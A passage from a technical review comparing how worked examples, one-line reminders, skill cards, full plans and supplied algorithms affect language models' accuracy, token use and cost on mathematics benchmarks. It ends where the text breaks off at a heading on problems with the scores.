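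A simpler possibility is that the smallest models stopped early. The 0.6B model solved only 7 of 112 problems with the template in the trace. On one AIME set it solved none of 30, writing about 2,700 tokens per problem compared with 10,100 when it reasoned freely. It may have attempted every step and failed to carry them out, or it may have copied the first step and guessed. Token counts alone would show a large saving in either case.

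### What the saving is worth

The paper lists Alibaba Cloud's prices, which allow a check on the money saved. For the three smallest models, a million input tokens cost $0.11 and a million output tokens $1.26. For the 1.7B model, free reasoning takes on average 290 input tokens and 10,389 output tokens per problem:

290 × $0.11 / 1,000,000 + 10,389 × $1.26 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0131

With the template in the trace, the averages are 337 input tokens and 7,661 output tokens, and the cost is about $0.0097. The template and the wording around it add almost nothing to the cost, because output costs more than eleven times as much per token as input at these prices. The saving is 26%, whereas Ahmed and colleagues report 39% for this model.

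A cheaper attempt is worth less if it fails more often, so the next table also divides the cost by the accuracy.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 problems, free | Template in trace | Cost per 1,000 correct answers, free | Template in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $12.39 | $4.32 | $75 | $80 |
| 1.7B | $13.12 | $9.69 | $29 | $30 |
| 4B | $11.79 | $10.31 | $18 | $15 |
| 8B | $22.17 | $19.66 | $34 | $31 |
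| 14B | $37.63 | $37.32 | $49 | $54 |

With a template in the prompt, every model used fewer tokens per problem, but only the 4B and 8B models used fewer per correct answer. The 0.6B and 1.7B models, which saved the most tokens per problem, used slightly more per correct answer. Time followed the same pattern as tokens, with the average wait falling by 79%, 36%, 15%, 12% and 0.3% from the smallest model to the largest.

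Cost per correct answer is a crude measure because it leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do, and a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may prefer to pay more for accuracy. But it does show that these savings are small compared with the effect of choosing another model. The 4B model costs the same per token as the 1.7B model, and with free reasoning it cost less per problem and solved 66% instead of 45%. Sampling several free solutions from the 4B model and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 80%, but used nearly four times as many tokens.

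### Other models and closer templates

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the comparison on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 with two models from outside the Qwen3 family. One was DLER-7B, trained with a length penalty, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the template, output was 12% to 24% longer in three of the four comparisons and 2% shorter in the other. Accuracy rose in three and stayed the same in one. The Llama model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 11 to 14 correct answers out of 27.

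With the template in the trace, output became 7% to 33% shorter in all four comparisons. DLER-7B became more accurate on both tests, while the Llama model solved two fewer AMC problems and its AIME score didn't change. As with Qwen3, the template's effect on length differed between the prompt and the trace, but putting it in the trace usually didn't make these models less accurate.

Better-matched templates seem to reduce the losses in Qwen3 but don't remove them. The near-duplicate test drew its library from copies of the test problems with altered constants, so a very good match should almost always exist. With the template in the prompt, output length changed by less than 2% for three of the four models and fell by 8% for the 1.7B model, while accuracy rose for three of the four. The steps apparently helped the models solve problems but did little to shorten their output. With the template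 in the trace, output length fell by 21% to 57%, but accuracy still dropped by 3 to 9 points for three models and stayed level for the 8B model.

Templates from a poor library do more harm. When the researchers kept only about a quarter of their templates, chosen at random, the 8B model's accuracy with the template in the trace was 17 points lower than with the full library. Accuracy would not have dropped so much if the model had ignored the template.

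### Evidence from other systems

The prompt had a stronger effect in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested short "skill cards" placed in the prompt. Each card summarises an earlier solution as a note on when to use an approach, what to do, what to avoid and what to check. On 10,000 problems from the DeepMath collection, output fell by 19% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22% for GPT-OSS-120B and 59% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. Accuracy changed by less than one point.

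This test uses far more than 112 problems, and the models are stronger. But the standard prompt containing the card also includes a request for concise reasoning, and the MATH-500 results show that such a request can shorten a trace by itself. The coding tests from the same study have no such request. Output there fell by 16% and 10% for two reasoning models and rose by 2% for a third, so the cards probably do reduce output somewhat. On 120 contest problems, mostly from the AIME, the effects were smaller. Output fell by 5% to 18% for four of five models and rose by 9% for the other. Accuracy rose for three models and fell for two, by no more than 2 points.

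The evidence on placing templates in the trace is less encouraging. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) inserted templates from the ReasonFlux library into the traces of three models. They averaged results over eight solutions per problem, which makes the scores steadier than those from single attempts. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B fell from 78.9% to 65.4% on AIME 2024 and from 58.6% to 50.0% on AIME 2025, but barely changed on MATH-500. Accuracy for the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, changed by less than 4 points on each test. The drop for Qwen3-32B agrees with the loss in Ahmed and colleagues' figures at 14 billion parameters, and is another sign that large models don't simply ignore a template in the trace.

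The placement may not be the problem. When Wu and colleagues instead inserted short procedures for one part of a problem, Qwen3-32B scored 82.5% and 76.7% on the same two AIME papers. Their system also discarded half of the solutions, favouring shorter ones, but this selection without the procedures gave only 79.2% and 59.1%.

Timing may matter as well. *ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) let the model reason to a provisional answer, then inserted a related problem with its solution into the trace and let the model continue. Qwen3-1.7B scored 35.6% on AIME 2025 this way, compared with 24.4% for ordinary reasoning and 23.3% with three such examples in the prompt. The method changed more than the examples' position, because it also used the provisional answer to choose the example and gave the model further chances to reconsider. Unrelated examples inserted in the same way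 raised the score to 27.8%, so some of the gain did not depend on the example's content. Still, the model started reasoning on its own before it saw an example, and a template at the opening of the trace replaces that start. In the logarithm problem, only free reasoning produced a real check.

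## Which guidance helps: worked examples, short reminders or a full plan?

An ordered list of steps in the prompt saved no tokens on competition mathematics in the Retrieval-of-Thought experiment. Among other forms of guidance, worked examples no longer raise the scores of strong models, but lists of one-line reminders have shortened reasoning by as much as 46% with no loss of accuracy. A full plan can raise accuracy a lot, at least when a much stronger model writes it for the exact problem. The evidence for each form comes from different models and problems, so it doesn't show which is best in general.

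### Worked examples mostly teach the answer format

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples still help models that already reason well. They ran open chat models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems). None was a reasoning model. In every prompt, they asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. In some prompts, they also included worked examples, usually eight.

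Worked examples did not make Qwen2.5-72B more accurate on GSM8K or MATH. Its GSM8K score rose from 91.58% without examples to 95.75% with eight, but this was because the examples showed the model how to end its answer in a way the standard marking program could read. The program took the last number in the response as the answer, which often went wrong when the model put its answer in a box. Once the researchers changed the program to read the box, the model scored 95.83% without examples, one problem more than with them. On MATH, it scored 81.64% without examples and 81.30% with them.

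The researchers then tried seven ways of choosing the examples, varied how many they used, and had two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, write better ones. These usually beat the traditional examples, and a few combinations slightly beat using no examples, but most gave no improvement.

In 2022, Kojima found that worked examples from a common-sense quiz helped a model considerably on a mathematics test when both were multiple-choice. The same examples helped much less on arithmetic problems with a different type of answer. The model seemed to learn the form of the answer from the examples more than the reasoning.

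Cheng and colleagues go further and conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. They damaged the examples by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases accuracy hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-72B did as well with half the words missing as with intact examples, or slightly better. They also plotted attention in Qwen2.5-7B and found that, as it wrote, the model attended little to the examples and much more to the instruction and the question.

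Another of their results suggests that models don't completely ignore the examples. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. The model always chose the most likely next token, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Adding the examples changed whether the model's answer was correct on about 14% of the test problems, about half for the better and half for the worse. An irrelevant change to the prompt might have done the same, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the examples. But a stable average can hide many changes in individual answers, which also matters for experiments with templates.

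Weaker models did benefit from examples, including Llama-3.2-1B and two older models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers define a strong model as one that does better without examples, so their claim that strong models don't need them is partly true by definition. The useful finding is that even Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, did best without examples.

Telling reasoning models to think step by step also adds little. A technical report from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested this on difficult science questions. It found average gains of about 3% for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a loss of 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5.

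### Rules about the answer, and a ban on working

If examples mostly teach format, a prompt could state the format instead. Vats, Min and colleagues compared two such prompts in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 28,000 computer-generated school problems, 500 from each of 56 subtopics. GPT-4o scored 28.83% with a "meta-prompt", which has strict formatting rules, and 39.02% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

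This experiment in effect compares writing out the reasoning with answering at once. The two prompts contain nearly the same seven rules about the final answer, such as writing "5" and not "x = 5". The main difference is that the meta-prompt forbids any working and tells the model to solve the problem internally. It contains no method for solving anything, so it isn't a solution template, and its worse result doesn't show that structured prompts fail.

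The researchers ran smaller follow-up tests on six subtopics, probably with 50 problems each, since every score is a multiple of 2%. On simplifying square roots, GPT-4o scored 2% when it had to answer without reasoning, 48% with brief reasoning and 52% with full reasoning. It also scored 42% with no formatting rules and 4% with simple ones, a drop the researchers attribute to "format anxiety". The scores cluster near 3% or 50%, so a simpler explanation is that the prompts with formatting rules also led the model to skip its reasoning.

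The results by subject are harder to believe. Chain-of-thought raised algebra scores from 15% to 48%, but scores on comparison problems, such as sorting numbers, fell from 50% to 18%. Thirteen subtopics had scores of 0%, including deciding whether a number is prime. Guessing on those 500 true-or-false questions would get about half right, so a score of zero suggests that the marking program couldn't match the answers, the same kind of fault that Cheng and colleagues found. The researchers suggest instead that explicit reasoning interferes with direct judgments, but in their own follow-up, reasoning raised the score on one sorting task from 28% to 76%, which is evidence against that explanation. The true advantage of chain-of-thought was therefore probably larger than ten points.

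### A handbook of one-line reminders

Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a model write reminders from its own solutions. They call each reminder a behaviour, and it consists of a name and a one-line instruction. The model was R1-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it wrote the behaviours in three steps:

1. It solves a problem in the ordinary way.
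2. It reads the problem and its solution again and reviews them. The prompt asks whether the answer and the logic are right, and what general rules would have shortened the work or prevented mistakes.
3. It turns the review into a list of named behaviours, which go into a "behaviour handbook".

One behaviour, systematic_counting, is to count possibilities by examining each digit's contribution, without missing cases or counting any twice. Others are facts, such as the formula for the area of a circle, or general habits, such as estimating whether an answer is reasonable.

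The researchers made two handbooks. The first has 785 behaviours from 1,000 MATH training questions. The second has 1,457 behaviours from the 60 questions in the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams, with 16 model solutions per question. At least for MATH, they used every solution, including those with wrong answers.

They then put behaviours from the handbooks in the prompts for new problems. MATH questions have topic labels, so the model received the behaviours for the question's topic. Each of the seven topics has between 91 and 144 behaviours. AIME questions have no such labels, so the system used embeddings to retrieve the 40 closest behaviours.

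The reasoning traces show how the model used them. In one problem, Hillary has eleven coins, all dimes and nickels, worth 75 cents. The model cites the behaviour for translating words into equations, then writes d + n = 11 and 10d + 5n = 75. This behaviour does the same job as the first step of the template for a sum and a product, but the model gets no guidance on solving the equations.

In another problem, the model has to find the probability that the product of two dice rolls is a multiple of 5. It counts the cases where the first die is a 5 and those where the second is. It then flags a possible double count of the double 5 and applies the behaviour for inclusion and exclusion, which gives (6 + 6 − 1)/36 = 11/36. The model used the reminder partway through, when the difficulty appeared, whereas a fixed list of steps would have had to anticipate it.

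Didolkar and colleagues tested R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500 and on the AIME papers for 2024 and 2025, under several hard limits on output length. The AIME scores are averages over 80 attempts per question. With the behaviours, the models used up to 46% fewer tokens, with similar or better accuracy. When the limit was generous, they saved tokens but solved about as many problems as they did without the behaviours. Hard limits favour shorter reasoning, because a model that runs out of tokens can't give an answer.

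The extra input costs little on a hard problem. If a behaviour averages 30 tokens, 40 of them add 1,200 input tokens. At the Alibaba Cloud prices quoted earlier, these cost about as much as 105 output tokens, a small fraction of a typical AIME trace. For an easier MATH problem with a full topic list of 91 to 144 behaviours, the extra input would cost as much as roughly 240 to 380 output tokens, which could cancel a good part of the saving. Writing the AIME handbook also took 960 solutions of up to 16,384 tokens each, plus the reviews, but this only has to be done once.

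#### When reminders made the output longer

The second experiment tested whether a model could use behaviours to improve its own answer to a question. R1-Llama-70B first attempted each AIME 2024 problem with a limit of 2,048 tokens, often too few to finish. In the baseline, it then read its attempt and wrote a revised solution. In the other version, it extracted behaviours from its attempts and solved the problem again with those behaviours in the prompt.

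The behaviours gave higher accuracy at almost every token limit, and the advantage reached 10% at the largest, 16,384 tokens. But the model also wrote more than the baseline did, so behaviours don't always shorten reasoning. In this test, they seem to have helped the model use extra tokens, whereas simple revision improved little with a higher limit.

The comparison also favours the behaviours because they came from 16 attempts at each question, up to 32,768 tokens in all, while the baseline revised a single attempt. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from writing the lessons as behaviours.

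#### Training on solutions written with reminders

In the third experiment, Didolkar and colleagues tried to remove the need for a handbook by fine-tuning models (training them further on selected examples). R1-Llama-70B wrote behaviours for each problem in a training set, then solved the same problem again with those behaviours in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, on these second solutions. Each training example paired a solution with the question alone, without the list of behaviours. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the same four models on R1-Llama-70B's ordinary solutions.

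On both AIME exams, the models trained on solutions with behaviours were more accurate at nearly every output limit and used fewer tokens than those trained on ordinary solutions. The difference was especially large for Qwen2.5-14B, which was not a reasoning model before this training. The two training sets had similar shares of correct solutions, 44.4% with behaviours and 42.7% for the ordinary ones, so better answers in the training data don't explain the improvement.

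The researchers conclude that the models learned useful ways of reasoning, not just to be brief. But the highest output limit in this test was 8,192 tokens. A model that writes shorter solutions will finish more AIME problems within that limit, so it will score higher even if its reasoning is no better. A test with a much higher limit would separate the two explanations.

### Does leaving the method open explain the saving?

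Reminders have no set order, and the model can use any or none of them. One bad reminder among 40 should do little harm, whereas a bad template can misdirect the whole solution. Reminders also let the model start a problem in its own way, which a template in the trace replaces. These differences plausibly explain why the handbook did better than Retrieval-of-Thought's templates.

But the two experiments differ in several other ways. The handbook went to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Ahmed and colleagues mostly tested models with 14 billion or fewer. Many of the handbook's behaviours are formulas or facts, which can spare the model a derivation whatever method it chooses. The AIME handbook also came from earlier papers of the same exam. Didolkar and colleagues didn't test the same content as an ordered list, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of leaving the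 method open.

Zhao and colleagues' study of skill cards comes closest to such a test. On 500 problems from the DeepMath collection, they kept the model, search method and prompt style the same and changed only what the system retrieved.

| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy, Doubao | Accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Worked examples | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Full reasoning traces | 91.0% | 89.8% |
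| Free-form summaries | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Skill cards, library of 2,500 | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Skill cards, library of 93,000 | 92.6% | 91.2% |

Skill cards from the small library were no better than worked examples, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 27 fewer problems with them than with no help. The model matched its unaided accuracy only with the two largest libraries, of 60,000 cards (90.8%) and 93,000 cards. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with library size, falling from 89.2% with 10,000 cards to 87.4% with 30,000. Even so, having a card that fits the problem seems to matter more than how the card is written. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the forms of guidance may still differ in how many tokens they save.

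Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that a fairly detailed procedure can help if it matches the part of the problem that the model is working on. They inserted procedures averaging about 208 tokens into reasoning traces. These are closer to templates than to one-line reminders, but they gave much better results than ReasonFlux templates inserted in the same way. To search the library of about 32 million entries, the model first wrote a short description of the simpler problem it needed to solve, without the incidental details. The system then presented the retrieved procedure as a hint from a related question.

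The reminders on skill cards do more than encourage brevity. Zhao and colleagues compared the cards with prompts that set a token budget or asked for very terse drafts. On the hardest problems, the brevity prompts reduced accuracy, sometimes to below the level of free reasoning, while the cards did not.

Zhao and colleagues also report that, on the hardest problems for GPT-OSS-120B, the cards raised accuracy from about 45% to about 80%. That gain is probably inflated because they chose the hard problems by how long the model's free reasoning had been, which selects attempts that went badly. A second free attempt at the same problems would probably also have been shorter and more accurate. The comparison with the brevity prompts is fairer because the model made fresh attempts under both conditions.

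### A full plan for a model that writes everything at once

The clearest evidence of a model following a plan comes from diffusion language models. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with an answer of fixed length in which every token is blank. At each step it predicts all the blanks together, keeps some of its predictions, and tries again with the rest, until no blanks remain. The prompt stays fixed. In the problem with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, such a model could fill in its final line while the quadratic equation above it was still blank.

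Diffusion language models can generate many tokens at once, which can be very fast but suits mathematics badly, because each step in a solution usually depends on the one before. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) proposed giving the model a plan that it could see from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger left-to-right model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the answer. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B then worked on the problem with the plan in its prompt.

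The planner wrote each of these plans for a single problem, so they aren't solution templates in the full sense. The most successful type combined a sentence of strategy with the important numbers. For example, the strategy might be to track eggs from production to sale, and the numbers would be 16 laid and 3 eaten each day. This type of plan raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.6% to 87.2%.

St Sauver then altered the plans to find out which parts mattered. The real plan scored 86.9% in this run.

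| Plan in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy | Change from no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real plan | 86.9% | +11.3 |
| Real plan with its words shuffled | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| Random tokens | 78.2% | +2.6 |
| No plan | 75.6% | – |
| Right strategy, altered numbers | 74.5% | −1.1 |
| Plan for another problem | 71.0% | −4.6 |
| Wrong strategy for this problem | 59.3% | −16.3 |

The wrong strategy hurt performance far more than a plan for another problem, probably because it looked relevant. The 16-point loss shows that the model did not ignore its prompt. Random tokens brought a small gain, so part of the plan's benefit did not come from its meaning, but the real plan gained over four times as much.

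St Sauver concludes from the 1.1-point loss that the model follows the strategy but works out its own numbers. The more informative comparison is with the real plan, where altering the numbers lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 74.5%. This removed the whole benefit even though the strategy was still right. Plans that contained only a strategy and no numbers scored 85.7%. Since the right strategy helped by itself and wrong numbers cancelled that help, the model must have been using the numbers as well. This favours general templates, because they contain no numbers that could be wrong.

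St Sauver also classified the 169 problems that the model got wrong when given a real plan. In 100 of them, the plan was right and the model made a mistake in the mathematics. The plan misled the model in 27, the answer was right but in the wrong format in 31, and the remaining 11 had no answer that the program could extract. None counted as ignoring the plan. Among these failures, adherence was high and execution was the main weakness. The classification leaves out any problems where the model ignored the plan and reached the right answer by its own method.

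#### The plan has to come from a better model

LLaDA-8B gained nothing from plans it wrote for itself, scoring 74.9%. Plans from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its accuracy to 68.8% and plans from Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 74.0%, while plans from Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model than Sonnet, raised it to 82.3%. LLaDA seems to have followed weak plans as readily as good ones. In the early steps, plans of every quality, and even random tokens, received more than their share of attention.

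The benefit also depended on the problems. On MATH-500, Sonnet's best plans raised LLaDA's accuracy from 35.8% to 41.8%. With the plans, the model solved 21.5% of the problems it had previously got wrong, but failed 21.8% of those it had previously got right. Accuracy rose only because the model had got most of the problems wrong without the plans. An outline of steps without computed answers, the type of plan most like a solution template, raised accuracy by 9.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.8 on MATH-500.

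Some of the improvement comes from a strong model helping a weak one. In 212 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the plan contained the final answer as a number that wasn't in the question. St Sauver estimates that these answers account for at most 12% of the gain. But a user who can pay to have Sonnet plan a grade-school problem could usually pay slightly more to have it solve the problem instead.

#### Would a left-to-right model follow the plan too?

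A diffusion model has special reason to rely on a plan, because its answer is blank at the first step and the prompt is the only meaningful text it has. In ten GSM8K problems, the plan made up 24% of the text and received 43% of the attention at the first step. By the last step, when the answer was nearly complete, the plan's share of attention had fallen to 25%. A left-to-right model can draw on each sentence it has already written as well as the plan. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens this way, while the diffusion model LLaDA had at most 256 tokens for its answer in these tests.

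St Sauver also gave the same plans to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model of the same size. Its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.7% on GSM8K, half of LLaDA's gain, and from 43.0% to 49.6% on MATH-500, slightly more than LLaDA's gain. Left-to-right models can therefore benefit from a plan. But St Sauver tested wrong strategies, altered numbers and shuffled plans only on LLaDA, so those tests don't show how closely Llama followed its plans. Neither model is a reasoning model, so the strong effect of a plan on LLaDA is weak evidence about reasoning models like Qwen3.

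### Supplied procedures for current agents

Most of the 2026 research on supplied procedures is about agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers give them "skills", packages of written instructions that the agent loads when needed. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 configurations of models and software on 87 tasks, with and without curated skills. The skills raised performance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points across configurations. Concise procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation, in line with the success of one-line reminders and 100-token plans.

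Who writes a skill also matters. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, cites an earlier result from the same benchmark in which curated skills raised performance by 16.2 points, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. The review attributes the drop to incorrect or overly specific advice. This fits LLaDA's failure to plan for itself, but R1-Llama-70B did benefit from its own handbook. One difference is that the handbook came from reviewing finished solutions, whereas LLaDA wrote its plan before trying the problem.

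*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) also drew on past attempts. A coding agent read records of 35 to 50 tasks and wrote a skill of 40 to 130 lines, with concrete rules based on what had gone wrong. The researchers gave the skill to GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode turned off. On the four sets of agent tasks tested, turning reasoning on multiplies the model's output by 3.0 to 5.1. On all four, the model with the skill had a higher success rate than the trade-off between the two modes would predict for the tokens it used. A skill can therefore replace some of the reasoning, but it may not always match the full reasoning mode.

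A template would probably bring smaller gains than these in mathematics. Agent tasks often depend on details that a model can't work out, such as how a particular program behaves, whereas a model has usually seen the standard methods of competition mathematics many times in training.

Skills can also be redundant for agents. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) notes that agents did worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks in existing benchmarks. It also reanalyses 180 runs of an agent in hacking contests, with documentation ranging from 591 to 36,001 tokens. The extra documentation brought little benefit and did harm in one setting. The paper's explanation is that the agent's tools already reported errors quickly and precisely, so the agent could correct its procedure as it went. A model solving an equation on its own gets no such feedback unless it substitutes its answer back into the original problem.

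## Can a model carry out a procedure that is fully spelled out?

Language models can usually carry out a short procedure when the prompt spells out every operation, but they become less reliable as the procedure gets longer. In a 2026 study, 15 open models averaged 63% accuracy on procedures with five arithmetic steps and 20% on those with 95. Some reasoning models can carry out much longer procedures when the steps are easier. In 2025, GPT-5 could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in a single response and usually get the right total.

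Researchers were putting detailed algorithms into prompts before reasoning models existed, notably in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Nova et al., 2022). The subject became controversial in June 2025, when a team at Apple reported that giving reasoning models an algorithm did not change the size of puzzle they could solve.

### Apple's puzzle test

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. For two of the puzzles, the researchers also added an algorithm to the prompt.

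One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to the third peg. The algorithm is short:

1. Move every disk except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

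Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the algorithm applies the same steps to each until only one disk has to move. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The other puzzle was Checker Jumping. Red checkers start on the left of a row and blue ones on the right, with one gap between them, and the two colours must swap places. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour. With n checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 15 for three of each.

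The models solved small puzzles reliably, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Adding the algorithm to the prompt did not meaningfully improve accuracy in either puzzle, and the collapse came at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because working out a solution should take far more computation than following one.

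The models may have gained nothing from the Tower of Hanoi algorithm because they already knew it. To address this, Shojaee and colleagues used Checker Jumping, whose solution models are less likely to have memorised. However, their algorithm for Checker Jumping is a search that tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, so following it literally could take many more operations than the solution has moves. The prompts for both puzzles also made using the algorithm as a scratchpad optional. A model that never tried it would get the same score as one that tried and failed.

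### Did the models run out of space?

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test's design caused the collapse. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the models' 64,000-token limit allows a 12-disk solution but not much more. Models also sometimes cut their lists of moves short on purpose, and one wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

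The token limit itself can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens, as Lawsen acknowledges. Deliberate shortening doesn't explain it well either, because a model that merely stopped early should have written correct moves up to that point. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten.

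They also tested whether randomness caused the failures, since models normally pick each token partly at random. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most likely token, it failed completely at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, and the programs took under 5,000 tokens. The tests were preliminary, and Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. They suggest that the models knew the algorithm, which would help explain why supplying it made so little difference. But they don't show that a model could carry out the algorithm, because the computer running the program carries out the steps. For a user who only wants the answer, having the model write a program is the better choice.

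Lawsen's other main objection was to the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models were marked wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases. They hadn't given the models an algorithm for this puzzle, so the mistake doesn't affect their result on whether models can follow one.

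### Splitting the puzzle into stages

If long outputs were the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. Each request gave the model the position reached so far and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

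This is good evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether models can follow a procedure, because the researchers reused Apple's prompts with minor changes and don't mention supplying the algorithm. Splitting the puzzle also makes part of the job harder. The algorithm starts from a complete stack, so a model that resumes partway through has to work out which of the nested smaller puzzles it is in.

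The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory of the moves. This version began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials it made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited River Crossing to solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take about 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat. A long solution that repeats a simple pattern can be easier to write than a short one in which every move needs care.

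*LEAD* (2026) describes a better-controlled version of the Apple test. The prompt contains the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model has to write the new position after every move. This makes it possible to tell whether the model chose the wrong move or recorded the result of the right move incorrectly, a difference that a list of moves can hide.

### Arithmetic with every step given

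The most detailed evidence on execution comes from *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a test that requires no puzzle-solving. Models receive two numbers and a list of simple operations, 5 to 95 steps long, and must perform the operations in order and return the last value. The paper creates 55,000 examples and tests 15 open models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi-K2.5, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters.

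One of their procedures has five steps. It starts with S1 = x and S2 = y, and here x is 6 and y is 3. The fourth column shows what happens if the model makes a mistake at step 2 but carries out every other step correctly.

| Step | Instruction | Correct value | Value after one slip | Step-level mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 9 | 9 | Right |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 6 | 7 | Wrong |
| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 2 | 2.333 | Right |
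| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 18 | 21 | Right |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 12 | 14 | Right |

Step-level checking applies each instruction to the model's own earlier values, with a tolerance of 0.1% for rounding. Since 7 / 3 is 2.333, step 3 counts as right even though the value should have been 2. The final answer of 14 is wrong, but only one step counts as a mistake. Panda and colleagues then calculate the share of steps completed before the first error, which here is one step out of five, or 20%.

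The check also shows what kind of mistake came first. If the model had computed S6 − S5 at the last step and gotten 16, it would have used a wrong operand. If it had computed S4 − S6 and gotten −12, it would have swapped the operands. Leaving out S5 but giving a value for S6 would be a skipped step.

#### What happened as the procedures grew

Averaged over all models and problem types, accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps. For the ten models that usually showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. The most common first error was an arithmetic slip. However, mistakes in keeping track of the procedure, such as wrong operands and skipped steps, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as procedures grew longer.

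Panda and colleagues also varied the look-back, which is how far back a step's inputs can come from. With a look-back of 1, each step after the first uses only S2 and the latest result. The last step in the table needs a look-back of at least 3, because it uses S4, which the model computed three steps earlier. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, accuracy on procedures with mixed operations fell from 32.4% with a look-back of 1 to 22.1% with a look-back of 7. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 46.3% to 37.6%, and most of that drop had occurred by a look-back of 4.

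Longer procedures also led to more under-execution, where the output contains fewer numbered steps than the procedure. For example, when procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 54 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Counting numbered steps is a crude measure of adherence, because a model can copy out "Step 4: S6 = S5 × S3" without computing anything. Among all outputs with the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct.

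Many outputs had no answer that the marking program could read. The share with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. Outputs without one made up 29% of the failures on the shortest procedures and 43% on the longest, so they account for much of the drop in accuracy.

#### Problems with the scores

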